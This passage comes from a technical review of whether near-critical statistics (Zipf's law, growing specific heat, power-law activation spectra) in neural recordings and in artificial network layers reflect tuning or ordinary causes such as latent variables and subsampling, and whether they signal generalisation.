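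These conditions suggest that class labels alone would not give a wide classifier layer a straight entropy curve. Suppose that each of ten classes activates its own equally large set of units, and that the units are otherwise independent. The class then strongly affects which units are active, but the population's entropy is the same for every class, so the energies stay narrowly clustered. If the classes differ in entropy, the energies form up to ten narrow peaks that move apart in proportion to N. Specific heat would therefore still grow, but the entropy curve would have steps. A continuous quantity such as brightness or contrast can fill the gaps between the peaks.

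Finding a plausible latent variable does not prove that it causes the near-critical statistics. Aitchison and colleagues measure its contribution as the share of the variance in energy that comes from differences in average energy between its values. For English word frequencies, part of speech accounted for 58% of this variance, and most individual parts of speech did not follow Zipf's law. In recordings from 30 mouse retinal cells under full-field illumination, with time since the stimulus began as the latent variable, the data as a whole followed Zipf's law, but data from any one moment followed it weakly or not at all.

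Antibody sequences from 14 zebrafish were a counterexample, because something other than sequence length, which had seemed a natural latent variable, must have produced Zipf's law. Length's share was below 0.5 in 12 of the 14 data sets, and the law held separately at each length.

### The retina authors' reply

In their 2014 preprint, Tkačik and colleagues objected mainly that the latent-variable argument requires many more neurons than independently fluctuating inputs. The retina had near-critical signatures both under a uniform flicker, which has only one input at a time, and under a random checkerboard, which has many, possibly more than there were recorded neurons. The researchers also doubted that broad fluctuations could explain why the signatures faded in models with slightly weaker or stronger correlations.

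The preprint also notes that many models of interacting units are mathematically equivalent to models of independent units that respond to a fluctuating field. A good fit from a model with pair couplings or from a latent-variable model therefore does not show whether the units are physically connected, however much data is used.

Aitchison and colleagues weaken the objection about the number of inputs. According to their analysis, a latent variable with as many dimensions as there are units can still produce Zipf's law, provided that it shifts the average energy by an amount proportional to N. The explanation therefore depends on whether the many inputs add up to a change in overall activity, which a simulation of a realistic retina could test.

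### A simulated retina without lateral connections

Nonnenmacher and colleagues simulated 316 retinal ganglion cells in a feedforward network, with no connections between the cells. Each cell responded to light in the centre of its small region of the image and was suppressed by light in the surrounding ring. Nearby cells shared random noise that imitated common input from earlier retinal cells. A cell fired in a 20-millisecond bin if its total input exceeded a threshold. The simulation roughly matched the firing rates, pairwise correlations and activity counts reported for salamander retinas, and nothing in it adjusted the network towards a critical point.

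The simulated cells then went through the same analysis as the real ones. The peak in specific heat grew linearly with the number of cells and moved towards T = 1. The peak also ranked in the same order across stimuli as in the recordings.

| Stimulus | Average correlation (simulated) | Peak specific heat (simulated) | Peak specific heat (recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 0.033 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
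| Natural images | 0.075 | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Full-field flicker | 0.341 | 3.09 | 2.4 |

The simulated peaks are 29% to 61% too high, so the model is not an accurate one of the retina. But it reproduces the growth in specific heat, the movement of the peak towards T = 1 and the order of the stimuli using only overlapping receptive fields, shared noise and a threshold. The checkerboard result is also relevant to the objection about the number of inputs, because the specific heat still grew even though the simulated patch of retina covered about 600 independently flickering tiles, nearly twice the number of cells.

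A simulation of this kind shows that ordinary mechanisms are enough to produce the growing peak, but not that they produce it in the animal, since the real retina has connections that the simulation lacks. Still, the peak is much weaker evidence for a special state if cells with no lateral connections produce it too.

### Why random subsampling makes specific heat grow

The growth follows from the way the groups are chosen. Let K be the number of active units in a group of n units. Its variance is

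Var(K) = n·v + n(n − 1)·c,

where v is the average variance of a single unit and c is the average covariance between two different units. If the groups are random, every pair in the recording is equally likely to be included, so c is the same on average at every group size. Unless c is zero, the second term grows as n². The energy of a state depends strongly on how many units are active, so its variance also grows as n². Dividing by n gives a specific heat that grows linearly.

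Physicists usually study size differently, by comparing a small magnet with a larger one. Away from a critical point, the extra atoms in the larger magnet are mostly too far apart to influence one another. The average covariance therefore falls roughly as 1/n, Var(K) grows only in proportion to n, and specific heat levels off. Adding neighbouring units to a group one by one has a similar effect.

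For example, in a ring of 1,000 units where each has a correlation of 0.1 with its ten nearest neighbours on either side and none with the rest, the variance of K per unit is three times what it would be for independent units. For groups of neighbours, this ratio is already 2.45 at 20 units and 2.89 at 100. For random groups, it is only 1.04 at 20 units and 1.20 at 100, and it keeps rising until the group includes the whole ring. An experimenter who can fit models to only 100 units would therefore see steady growth under random sampling and near saturation under ordered sampling, from the same data.

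The simulated retina behaved in this way. Under natural images and the checkerboard, specific heat grew more slowly at large n when Nonnenmacher and colleagues added neighbouring cells than when they drew cells at random. In larger simulations where they added neighbouring cells, it levelled off once the group was much wider than the range of the correlations. The full-field flicker correlated all cells regardless of distance, so specific heat grew linearly under both methods.

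The peak also moves towards T = 1 almost unavoidably. Nonnenmacher and colleagues proved this for flat models, which use only the number of active units. At temperature T, the total weight of states with a fraction r of their units active scales as exp[n(1 − 1/T)η(r)]. A large population therefore settles with half its units active above T = 1, and with all of them silent or all of them active below it. The specific heat stays finite in both cases. The exponent vanishes only at T = 1, which leaves the original spread of activity and a specific heat that grows with n.

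The proof's two exceptions are a population of independent units and a population whose active fraction switches between two values with equal entropy, such as 0.2 and 0.8. Otherwise, the exact distribution of activity counts hardly matters. When Nonnenmacher and colleagues scrambled the simulated retina's distribution into an unrealistic one, the specific heat still grew, with its peak at T = 1.

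### What the formula implies for an artificial layer

The flat model also gives the rate of growth. For large n, the specific heat at T = 1 is n times the variance of η(r), where r is the fraction of active units. If r varies only a little around its mean μ, then η(r) changes by about ln[(1 − μ)/μ] times the change in r. The variance of r in a large population is ρμ(1 − μ), where ρ is the average correlation between units. The specific heat therefore grows by approximately

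ρμ(1 − μ)[ln((1 − μ)/μ)]²

for each unit added. Without ρ, this expression is the specific heat of independent units with the same mean activity. Correlation simply multiplies that baseline by a factor that increases with the size of the group.

Suppose that units in a layer are active for 20% of inputs and have an average correlation of 0.05. The formula gives 0.05 × 0.16 × 1.92, or 0.0154 per unit. The total is about 1.5 at 100 units and 15 at 1,000, compared with a constant 0.31 for independent units. A correlation of 0.05 would be unremarkable in a layer whose units all process the same image, yet at 1,000 units it produces fifty times the value for independent units.

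The weak-correlation formula is slightly too high here. Nonnenmacher and colleagues also derived an exact large-n rate for a shared activity probability that follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. That rate is 0.0145 for the same mean and correlation. Differences between units have a larger effect. In the simulated retina, specific heat peaked at 4.02 in the flat model and at 1.32 in the K-pairwise model, which allows for those differences. The formula is therefore better at predicting which way specific heat will move than its value in a real layer.

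The threshold matters a great deal because it sets μ. With ρ fixed at 0.05, the specific heat grows by 0.022 per unit if the top 10% of each unit's values count as active, and no threshold gives a much higher figure. It grows by only 0.002 per unit if the top 40% count as active. At the median, μ = 0.5, the logarithm is zero and the leading term vanishes. A smaller term of about ρ²/2 remains, so 1,000 units would have a specific heat of roughly 1.2 from this source, compared with 14.5 at μ = 0.2. Changing the threshold can therefore create or nearly remove the signature even when the network stays the same.

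In practice ρ also changes with the threshold, so it should be measured on the binary states rather than the raw activations. If a shared influence makes all units more variable without changing their averages, their raw activations may be uncorrelated. With a high threshold, the binary states of the same units are correlated, because all the units cross the threshold more often when the influence is strong.

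A comparison between two networks, or between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, should therefore report mean activity (μ) and correlation (ρ) alongside specific heat. With fixed thresholds, inputs that raise mean activity from 10% to 20% would reduce the growth rate by nearly a third even if the correlations stayed the same. A monitor could detect that change from mean activity alone, without fitting a model.

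### Controls for an artificial network

An artificial network allows more thorough controls than a retina, but shuffling responses across repeated showings of the same input, as in the retina study, would change nothing in a deterministic layer, because the full input is a latent variable that fully determines the activations. A useful control would test whether a much simpler description of the input, such as its class or brightness, is enough to explain the statistics.

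**Shuffling within class** permutes each unit's binary values among inputs of the same class, independently of the other units. This preserves how often each unit is active for each class but destroys any further coordination between units. If specific heat still grows almost as fast as before, differences between classes are enough to explain the growth. If the growth largely disappears, something also coordinates the units within classes, but it could still be an ordinary property of the inputs, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit.

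A simple calculation predicts the effect of shuffling each unit's activations separately within each class, before any model is fitted. The covariance between two units is the sum of the covariance between their class averages and their average covariance within classes. The shuffle removes the covariance within classes and keeps the rest. For a language model, the class could be the topic, the type of document or the current token.

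Repeating the shuffle within narrower groups, such as images of the same class and similar brightness, tests more detailed explanations. The groups must stay large, because with only one input per group there is nothing to permute, and the signature would remain whatever its cause. Aitchison and colleagues' measure of explained energy variance is a useful additional check, with energies taken from a fitted model and the class as the latent variable. It also needs large groups, since very small ones can appear to explain variance by chance.

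One control is to pass the same inputs through a network of the same design with its initial random weights, using thresholds that give each unit the same mean activity as in the trained network. Without matched thresholds, the comparison would mix the effect of training with the effect of μ. If the growth and the entropy curve are similar in both networks, training did not create the signature. The inputs may be responsible, much as power-law spectra in the inputs can carry over to a layer.

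The layer can be compared with an artificial population that has the same mean activities and pairwise correlations but no other deliberate structure. One way to build this population is to draw correlated numbers from a multivariate normal distribution and count each unit as active when its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds set the means, and the correlations between the numbers can be adjusted until the binary correlations match. If this population has the same specific heat as the layer, the specific heat contains little information beyond means and correlations. This is probably the most important control for a proposed warning signal, because average correlation takes far less computation than specific heat.

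Carcamo and Lynn used two related controls on mouse recordings. They shuffled each neuron's activity over time, which moved the fitted models away from criticality and towards independence. Some chance correlations remained because the recordings were finite, so they also calculated the result for exactly independent neurons with the same mean activity. The apparent positive interactions then disappeared. The same calculation is easy to do for a neural network layer and avoids mistaking chance correlations for real ones.

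**Ordered subsampling** takes groups of neighbouring units from a layer with a spatial layout, for comparison with random groups of the same sizes. If growth levels off in the neighbouring groups, the linear growth in the random groups came from the sampling method. Continued growth is harder to interpret, because brightness or any other property of the whole image can correlate distant units, as the flicker did in the simulated retina. For a fully connected layer, the closest alternative is to compare networks trained at several widths.

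### Where the neuroscience dispute stands

A growing specific heat or a straight entropy curve is now weak evidence of tuning. The separate question of whether brains operate near a critical point in their dynamics is still open.

The study of drug-treated cortex slices by Simões and colleagues fits the idea that specific heat mainly tracks correlation. Pairwise correlations were close to zero in the subcritical slices, where the peak was mostly missing, higher in the critical slices, and much higher in the supercritical ones. Where a peak appeared, it grew more slowly than linearly, but this does not contradict the formula over a narrow range of sizes. Between 10 and 60 electrodes, a constant baseline plus linear growth with ρ = 0.03 would look like a power law with an exponent of about 0.43, close to the 0.42 found in critical slices.

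Subsampling cannot be the whole explanation, though. Simões and colleagues also simulated spiking networks built at sizes from 20 to 100 neurons, and the peak still grew with size. Its exponent was 0.41 in critical networks and 0.70 in supercritical ones, so it grew faster in networks past the critical point. They suggest that models that include timing may separate the two conditions better.

Carcamo and Lynn explain why fitted models end up near a critical point. Their model matches only two statistics: the mean activity, m, on a scale from −1 for complete silence to 1 for full activity, and the variance of the population's average activity. It has two parameters, a bias h towards activity or silence and an interaction strength. The model's critical points lie where h = 0 and the interaction strength is at least 1. For large populations, the fitted bias is approximately

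h = artanh(m/m₀) / (N·m₀),

where m₀² is m² plus the variance of the average activity, and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Under random subsampling that variance settles at the average covariance, so m₀ becomes constant and h shrinks as 1/N. Any population with a positive average correlation therefore approaches the critical line. The 146 recordings did so even though their correlation strengths differed by nearly two orders of magnitude.

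The same paper weakens what had looked like the retina study's best evidence for tuning, which was that specific heat, at fixed firing rates, peaked close to the interaction strength that described the data. When Carcamo and Lynn rescaled the interactions in models of three populations of mouse neurons, holding mean activity fixed, specific heat again peaked at the fitted strength. Such a peak is therefore a feature of fitting these models to large correlated populations, and does not require the animal to adjust its correlations.

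Carcamo and Lynn's model is deliberately crude. It leaves out which neurons are active, and its critical line marks a first-order transition, where activity jumps abruptly, instead of the continuous kind usually meant in discussions of brain criticality. This is why the model's specific heat peaks somewhat above T = 1. They expect richer models to behave similarly but have not shown it. They also state that a brain can have signatures of criticality without being critical.

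Latent variables can also imitate avalanche criticality. In *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg simulated 1,024 unconnected neurons responding to five slowly changing latent inputs. Avalanche sizes and durations followed approximate power laws, with exponents of 1.89 and 2.11. The simulation also passed a stricter test called the crackling relation, which predicts the exponent for how average size grows with duration. The predicted value, the duration exponent minus 1 divided by the size exponent minus 1, was 1.24, and so was the fitted value. A single input also produced these statistics if it changed slowly enough, and the result held over a wide range of input strengths and firing thresholds.

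Mariani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the critical signatures of neural activity*, found both power-law avalanches and long-range spatial correlations in the cortex of four rats. In their model, a shared change in noise strength was enough to produce avalanches that satisfied the crackling relation. Adding interactions inferred from the recordings barely changed the avalanche exponents but reproduced the spatial correlations. They conclude that avalanches can come from outside influences while long-range correlations reflect internal connections. That division is partly built into the model, because shared changes in noise strength cannot correlate the raw activity of two units. In the simulated retina, however, shared input produced long-range correlations without any lateral connections.

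Avalanche statistics also do not show how well a population represents its inputs. In simulations, Morrell and colleagues found two regimes with critical avalanches, and the neurons carried more information about the latent variable in one than in the other.

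## State counts in hidden layers and generalisation

Zipf's law in a network layer could still be associated with good or bad performance even if it has an ordinary cause. Song and colleagues came closest to testing this with the statistic used for the retina. They counted the states in each hidden layer of a trained network and compared the counts with how well the network generated images from that layer. They summarised the counts with two numbers, resolution and relevance.

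### Resolution and relevance

Suppose that M inputs pass through a layer, that state s occurs k_s times, and that m_k different states occur exactly k times each. Resolution is the information-theoretic entropy of the states:

H[s] = −Σ (k_s/M) log₂(k_s/M), summed over states.

It ranges from zero, when all inputs share one state, to the ceiling of log₂ M bits. Relevance is the entropy of the frequencies:

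H[k] = −Σ (k·m_k/M) log₂(k·m_k/M), summed over values of k.

Here k·m_k/M is the share of inputs whose state occurs exactly k times. Relevance is high when inputs are spread across very common states, rare states and states in between. The table shows five ways to group 16 inputs.

| How often each state occurs | Resolution (bits) | Relevance (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 states, once each | 4 | 0 | 4 |
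| 4, 2, 2, and eight states once each | 3.25 | 1.5 | 4.75 |
| 8, 4, and four states once each | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Four states, 4 times each | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One state, 16 times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these groupings have a resolution of 2 bits, but only the uneven one has any relevance.

Cubero, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Criticality arises in Most Informative Representations*, explain why uneven counts might matter. If an observer knows nothing about the states except their counts, two states with the same count are interchangeable. The observer can then learn about the process that produced the data only from differences in the counts. On this view, relevance is an upper limit on the useful information per input, and the rest of the resolution is noise.

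The limit can be very loose. *Quantifying relevance in learning and inference* (Marsili and Roudi, 2022) uses it to bound how many model parameters a data set can support. For 895 votes by the nine justices of the US Supreme Court, the bound is 626 parameters, although a model with 45 describes the votes well.

Relevance also depends on a strong assumption when applied to a network layer, where a state is a string of ones and zeros. Two states that differ in a single unit probably represent similar inputs, but relevance does not account for this similarity. If every input has its own state, relevance is zero however good the representation is.

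The power law comes from asking which set of counts has the most relevance at a given resolution. The standard method is to maximise H[k] + βH[s] while holding the number of inputs fixed, where β is a constant that sets the resolution. (Marsili and Roudi write it as μ.) If m_k can vary continuously, setting the derivative to zero gives

log(k·m_k) = constant − β log k,

so m_k is proportional to k to the power −(β + 1). The constant β is also an exchange rate, because giving up one bit of resolution along this optimal curve buys β bits of relevance. Above β = 1, compressing the representation gains more relevance than it costs in resolution. Below 1, it gains less. At β = 1 one bit buys exactly one bit, the sum of the two quantities is at its maximum, and m_k falls as 1/k², which is Zipf's law.

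These power laws become straight lines with slope β when entropy is plotted against energy, as in the retina work. The number of states that occur at least k times falls roughly as k to the power −β, and a state's energy is −ln k plus a constant.

Chance alone can produce substantial relevance. If 60,000 inputs fall at random into 600 equally likely states, each state receives about 100 inputs, give or take 10, and these differences give a relevance of about 5.3 bits at a resolution of 9.2 bits. Cubero and colleagues therefore plot a curve for random groupings alongside the theoretical maximum. A layer's relevance is hard to interpret without comparing it with both curves at the same resolution.

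### The deep belief network experiment

Song and colleagues trained a deep belief network, which is a stack of simpler networks called restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has one layer of visible units and one of binary hidden units, and learns without labels to assign high probability to its training data. Its hidden states then become the training data for the next machine. The network had ten hidden layers, narrowing from 500 units to 5. They trained it on 60,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then set every hidden unit to its more probable value, so that each image had a single state per layer, and averaged their results over 12 networks.

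Resolution fell from each layer to the next. Relevance rose up to the eighth layer and then fell. It was close to the theoretical maximum through the sixth layer. The state counts followed power laws, and β decreased with depth. The sixth layer, which had 25 units, was closest to Zipf's law and had the largest sum of resolution and relevance.

To generate digits from a layer, Song and colleagues started with 60,000 random states. They passed activity back and forth between that layer and the one below 10,000 times, then sent the result down to the pixels. A separate classifier with a 1.6% error rate labelled the images. The score, called generation ability, was

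1 / Σ P ln(P/Q), summed over the ten digits,

where P is a digit's share of the training images and Q its share of the generated ones. The sixth layer scored highest. The second layer produced varied images, some of them odd-looking, and the tenth produced stereotyped ones. In other deep, narrowing networks, and in a network trained on images of lowercase letters, the best-scoring layer was again the one closest to Zipf's law.

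Three controls help to show where the power laws came from:

- **Shuffled pixels.** When the same kind of network learned from images with shuffled pixels, most layers had either very high or very low resolution. Those in between had much less relevance than the maximum, so the result depends on structure in the data.
- **K-means clustering.** This standard algorithm sorted the original images into between 4 and 16,384 clusters. Relevance was lower than in the network, and the cluster sizes did not follow a power law. This rules out the idea that any grouping of the digits would produce one, but k-means tends to make clusters of similar size, so it is a fairly easy control to beat.
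- **Untrained weights.** With random weights, most layers again had very high or very low resolution. But the layers that happened to fall in between had high relevance and power-law counts.

The untrained network is the most important case for judging the signature as a warning signal, because it shows that a layer can have the signature before it has learned anything. Song and colleagues conclude that learning mainly spreads the layers across the range of resolutions. The comparison between trained and untrained networks is imperfect, since hidden units in an untrained network often have probabilities near 0.5, and setting them to the more probable value can change the statistics.

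Shallow networks, and deep ones that did not narrow, also had roughly power-law state counts, but they had lower relevance and generated digits poorly. A power law alone therefore did not distinguish networks that generated digits well from those that did not.

The researchers binarised the last hidden layer of ordinary classifiers, both multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks, and found power laws there too. Layers with β below 1 had substantial classification error.

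### What the experiment measured

Generation ability compares ten label frequencies, not accuracy on new images. A network that stored one training image of each digit and reproduced all ten equally often would score almost perfectly, so the score cannot distinguish generalisation from memorisation. It also exaggerates small differences near a perfect match. If one digit made up 12% of the generated images, another 8%, and the rest 10% each, the score would be about 245. Changing the 12% and 8% to 11% and 9% would raise it to about 995.

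The classification error has a different weakness. Song and colleagues defined it as the share of inputs whose label differs from the majority label for their state. If every input has its own state, this error is zero, even in a layer that has learned nothing about digits. If the layer has only a few states, different digits must share them, so an error at low β is almost inevitable. The researchers also reported the classifiers' accuracy on test images, but they plotted it against the number of hidden units and compared β only with the error based on shared states.

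The match between Zipf's law and the layer that generalises best could also come from the shape of the network. As the layers narrow, β falls from above 1 to below 1, so it is likely to be close to 1 in some intermediate layer. An intermediate layer is also likely to generalise best, since the early layers retain too much detail and a five-unit layer has only 32 possible states. The match recurred in several networks, which is stronger evidence, but width, depth and β changed together in all of them. A better test would compare layers of the same width and resolution in networks that generalise differently.

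Song and colleagues do not claim to have found a physical critical point. They warn that the analogy with statistical physics can be misleading here and note that Zipf's law can arise in much more general settings.

### Why an efficient representation might look critical

Cubero and colleagues argue that an efficient representation of complex data should have near-critical statistics. A good representation gives the same state to inputs that differ only in irrelevant detail, and different states to inputs that differ in ways that matter. If the data have a rich structure, some states will cover many inputs and others very few. The energies will then spread over a wide range, which straightens the entropy curve.

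This account is very close to the latent-variable explanation. Cubero and colleagues note the similarity, and identify the hidden variables in that explanation with the features that an informative representation captures. The two accounts differ mainly in whether the shared quantity is useful. State counts cannot show whether it is, because a layer that responds strongly to brightness could have the same broad range of energies as one that responds to the shape of a digit.

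The theory also differs from the claim that a system is at a phase transition, which requires some parameter to have a special value. Marsili and Roudi call power-law counts "statistical criticality". They distinguish this from physical criticality and say it does not require a system to be at a critical point or at the edge of chaos. An ordinary physical system has fixed energies, but training a network changes its energies. If training pushes the network towards high relevance, the energies spread out without any parameter needing to be finely tuned.

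Marsili and Roudi link Zipf's law to one kind of transition, which concerns compression. Starting from a sample that follows the law, they calculated what new samples would look like under a slight preference for lower resolution, and found that the new samples collapsed onto a single repeated state. When the starting sample was drawn from equally likely states, the collapse required a stronger preference. They compare this to mode collapse, in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of image. The calculation reweights hypothetical samples, so it does not show that a trained network with Zipf-like counts is about to fail.

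Cubero and colleagues also use the theory to reinterpret the retina's specific heat. If energies are evenly spread between zero and some maximum, their variance is one twelfth of the maximum squared, so the growing peak would reflect a range of energies that widens as the population grows. Marsili and Roudi add that a peak can be misleading, because variance is greatest when the energies split into two distant groups. In a restricted Boltzmann machine trained on MNIST, specific heat peaked well below T = 1, where the energies had split in this way, while relevance peaked close to T = 1.

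### Evidence that relevance tracks learning

In *Maximal Relevance and Optimal Learning Machines*, Duranthon, Marsili and Xie (2019) test the theory on small models that learn without labels. They first argue that relevance sets a lower limit on the information that a layer's states carry about the features it has extracted. They assume that states with the same features are equally probable, so that energy depends only on the features. The limit may not be close to the true value.

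Among the models tested, those that assigned the highest probability to the data also had the highest relevance. The energies of small restricted Boltzmann machines spread out during training, as the theory predicts. Tuning a model to its critical point improved learning where such a point existed, but models without one could also learn well. These results support a link between relevance and how well a model fits the data, which is different from how well it performs on new data.

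One model in the study, a Gaussian machine, learned with no change in relevance. Its units take continuous values that follow a bell curve, and training shifts all its energies by the same amount, which leaves their spread unchanged. The machine still learns the averages and correlations of its data. Duranthon and colleagues reply that it learns nothing about the shape of the distribution, which it assumes from the start. Even so, constant relevance does not prove that a network has stopped learning.

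Clustering offers another test, because researchers can compare the clusters with known categories. Marsili and Roudi review a study in which Sikdar and colleagues compared many clustering algorithms on many data sets. When each algorithm produced the correct number of clusters, resolution, not relevance, was the best guide to which one had come closest to the true categories. Marsili and Roudi respond that these data sets had many points per cluster, so relevance could differ little from resolution. In their own analysis of 4,000 stocks, the sum of resolution and relevance was the better guide when the clusters were numerous and small. The usefulness of relevance therefore seems to depend on how many data points there are per state.

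A study of 65 rat neurons is more encouraging. It varied the width of the time bins, plotted relevance against resolution for each neuron, and scored the neuron by the area under the curve. The 20 highest-scoring neurons predicted the rat's position about as accurately as the 20 chosen for their known spatial information, even though the score used no position data. This is good evidence that relevance can pick out informative units, but it does not show that a whole population with high relevance generalises well.

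### What the theory predicts for a poorly generalising layer

If the theory is right, near-critical statistics are a sign of a good representation, so the warning sign should be their absence. β should be above 1 in a layer that keeps too many irrelevant distinctions, as might happen if it stored individual examples, and below 1 in a layer that merges inputs needing different answers. A layer that has found little structure should have low relevance for its resolution, like the intermediate layers trained on shuffled pixels.

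These predictions do not justify treating every departure of β from 1 as a warning sign. The deep belief network was a working model, yet it had layers on both sides of Zipf's law. Duranthon and colleagues also stress that comparisons of relevance make sense only at equal resolution. Otherwise, a change in the number of active units or in the threshold could look like a change in the quality of the representation.

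Wide layers are a practical problem because almost every input can have its own state, which makes relevance close to zero. An experimenter can instead measure small groups of units and vary the group size to trace relevance against resolution, but a network could fail because of patterns that involve many more units.

A limited search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no study testing whether relevance or closeness to Zipf's law predicts generalisation in a modern network. Researchers still use the framework elsewhere. For example, *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* (2025) applies it to word frequencies.

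The closest recent work is *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* by Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), who used state counts to decide which hidden units to keep. They recorded whether each unit's output was positive or negative, counted the resulting states, and looked for the subset of units that preserved the most information about those counts. Their measure, mapping entropy, is related to relevance because it does not increase when equally common states are merged. On a synthetic task with 30 hidden units and on shifted MNIST digits, networks reduced to the selected units performed better than those reduced to random subsets of the same size, most clearly when few units remained. This result links state counts to predictive performance, but the method ranks units within a network that already works. The study did not test whether the counts can identify a network that will do badly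 on new inputs.

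## The activation spectrum, robustness and representation quality

State counts stop being useful in wide layers, where almost every input has its own state. The activation spectrum avoids this problem because it uses the raw activations, without thresholding them or counting states. A spectrum that decays too slowly is also claimed to indicate fragility, because small changes to the input can then cause large changes in activity.

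### Computing the spectrum and fitting α

The activations of a layer's N units across M inputs have an N × N covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues form the layer's activation spectrum. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activity along one of N perpendicular directions, called principal components. The eigenvalues are ordered from largest to smallest. If the n-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to n^(−α), where α is the spectral exponent, then a plot of its logarithm against log n is roughly a straight line with slope −α.

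The table shows what different exponents mean for a layer with 1,000 components. Effective dimension here is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. It is 1,000 if all components have equal variance and 1 if one component has all the variance.

| α | Variance in the first ten components | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 510 |
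| 1 | 39% | 34 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 94% | 2.5 |

Centring subtracts each unit's mean activation, and without it the spectrum gains a large first eigenvalue. For 1,000 independent units that each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, every eigenvalue of the centred spectrum is 1, but without centring the first is 1,001 and the rest are still 1. Lower eigenvalues usually change little, because each centred eigenvalue lies between the uncentred one of the same rank and the next one down. The algorithm for α in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) does not centre the activations, so its results are comparable with centred ones only if the fit leaves out the first few components.

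After centring, M inputs give at most M − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, and a small sample makes the spectrum look steeper than it is. If 1,000 uncorrelated units have equal variance, random-matrix theory predicts that 2,000 inputs will give eigenvalues from about 0.09 to 2.9 times the true value. With 10,000 inputs, the range narrows to about 0.47 to 1.7. Refitting α on half of the inputs is a quick way to check whether the sample is large enough.

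Convolutional layers apply each filter at every position in the image, so the experimenter must decide what counts as a unit. Flattening treats each filter at each position as a separate unit, so a layer with 64 filters on a 16-by-16 grid has 16,384 dimensions. Average pooling keeps one number per filter, which reduces the same layer to 64 dimensions. The flattened spectrum includes correlations between neighbouring positions, and these depend heavily on the images. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, researchers usually record the activations of a single summary token.

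The fit window, the range of eigenvalue ranks used to fit the line, can reverse a conclusion. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) used ranks 11 to 200, because the leading components of a ten-class classifier mostly reflect the differences between class averages. In *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020) used ranks 1 to 10, so the two exponents were fitted to ranks that do not overlap.

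*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tested several windows on 260 vision models. The correlation between α and accuracy at classifying photographs of flowers was 0.32 when the window ran from rank 10 to 90% of the dimensions, and −0.29 when it stopped halfway, with both values statistically significant. This is partly because real spectra are often not straight. The spectra plotted in the paper for models with about 1,000 dimensions are largely flat and then drop sharply, so the slope depends on how much of the drop the window includes.

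### Mouse visual cortex and the smoothness argument

Interest in exponents near 1 comes largely from Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while showing each of about 2,800 natural images twice. A neuron's response to the same image varies between showings. To exclude this variance, which is unrelated to the image, they used cross-validated PCA, which counts only the variance along each principal component that recurs in both showings. The variance of the n-th component was roughly proportional to 1/n. The result was similar for images that had been whitened to flatten their own power-law spectrum.

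Stringer and colleagues interpret this as a compromise between efficiency and robustness. A flat spectrum lets a population carry the most information, because its units are uncorrelated. But if the spectrum decays too slowly, the code cannot be smooth. They proved that if the inputs can vary in d independent ways, the eigenvalues of an infinitely large population must decay faster than n to the power −(1 + 2/d) for activity to be a continuous and differentiable function of the input. The limiting exponent is 2 for d = 2, 1.2 for d = 10 and 1.02 for d = 100, so for complex inputs such as photographs it is probably only slightly above 1.

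A rough argument shows where the bound comes from. Total variance is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the sum of n to the power −α over all n is finite only if α is greater than 1. Differentiability requires faster decay because later components respond to finer detail. If the components are wave patterns in d dimensions, the number of patterns with frequency up to k grows as k to the power d. The n-th pattern therefore has a frequency of about n to the power 1/d, and its squared slope grows as n to the power 2/d. The population's average squared sensitivity is the sum of

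n^(−α) × n^(2/d),

which is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. With slower decay, fine details contribute so much that a tiny change to the input can alter the population's activity greatly.

This supports a fragility test less strongly than it seems to. The theorem concerns infinite populations. Any finite spectrum has a finite sum, and a ReLU network is continuous whatever its α. Fast decay is also necessary but not sufficient for smoothness. If every unit in a layer copied the same on-off detector, the spectrum would have only one non-zero eigenvalue, yet activity would jump at the detector's threshold.

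The mouse exponent is also in dispute. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed that cross-validated PCA can underestimate α, because noise tilts the estimated components away from the directions in which the signal varies most. In simulations resembling the mouse recordings, the estimate was too low whether or not the noise and the signal shared the same directions. Pospisil and Pillow instead computed unbiased estimates of the averages of the eigenvalues, their squares and higher powers, and fitted a spectrum to those averages.

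Their reanalysis found a broken power law, with slow decay among the leading components and faster decay after them. About ten components accounted for some 30% of the variation. The later part had an exponent of about 1.2, steeper than the proposed limit of α = 1. An exponent of 1.2 satisfies the smoothness bound for any d above 10, so the mouse code may well be smooth, but it no longer appears to lie exactly at the limit.

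### Why an exponent of 1 is not a phase transition

In the mouse work, "critical" refers to the boundary between spectra that permit a smooth code and those that do not. That boundary comes from a condition for an infinite sum to converge, not from a change in how interacting units behave together.

A population with α = 1 and no phase transition is easy to build. One example starts with 1,000 independent numbers drawn from normal distributions with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A rotation then mixes them, so that each unit's activity is a different combination of the numbers and the spectrum is exactly 1/n. Each number adds one half to the variance of the log probability density, so the specific heat per unit is one half for any population size and any α. Raising α from 0.8 to 1.2 therefore doesn't change the collective behaviour, even though α passes through 1.

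Nor is a 1/n spectrum the same as Zipf's law, which ranks whole states by probability instead of directions by variance.

### Networks forced to have a 1/n spectrum

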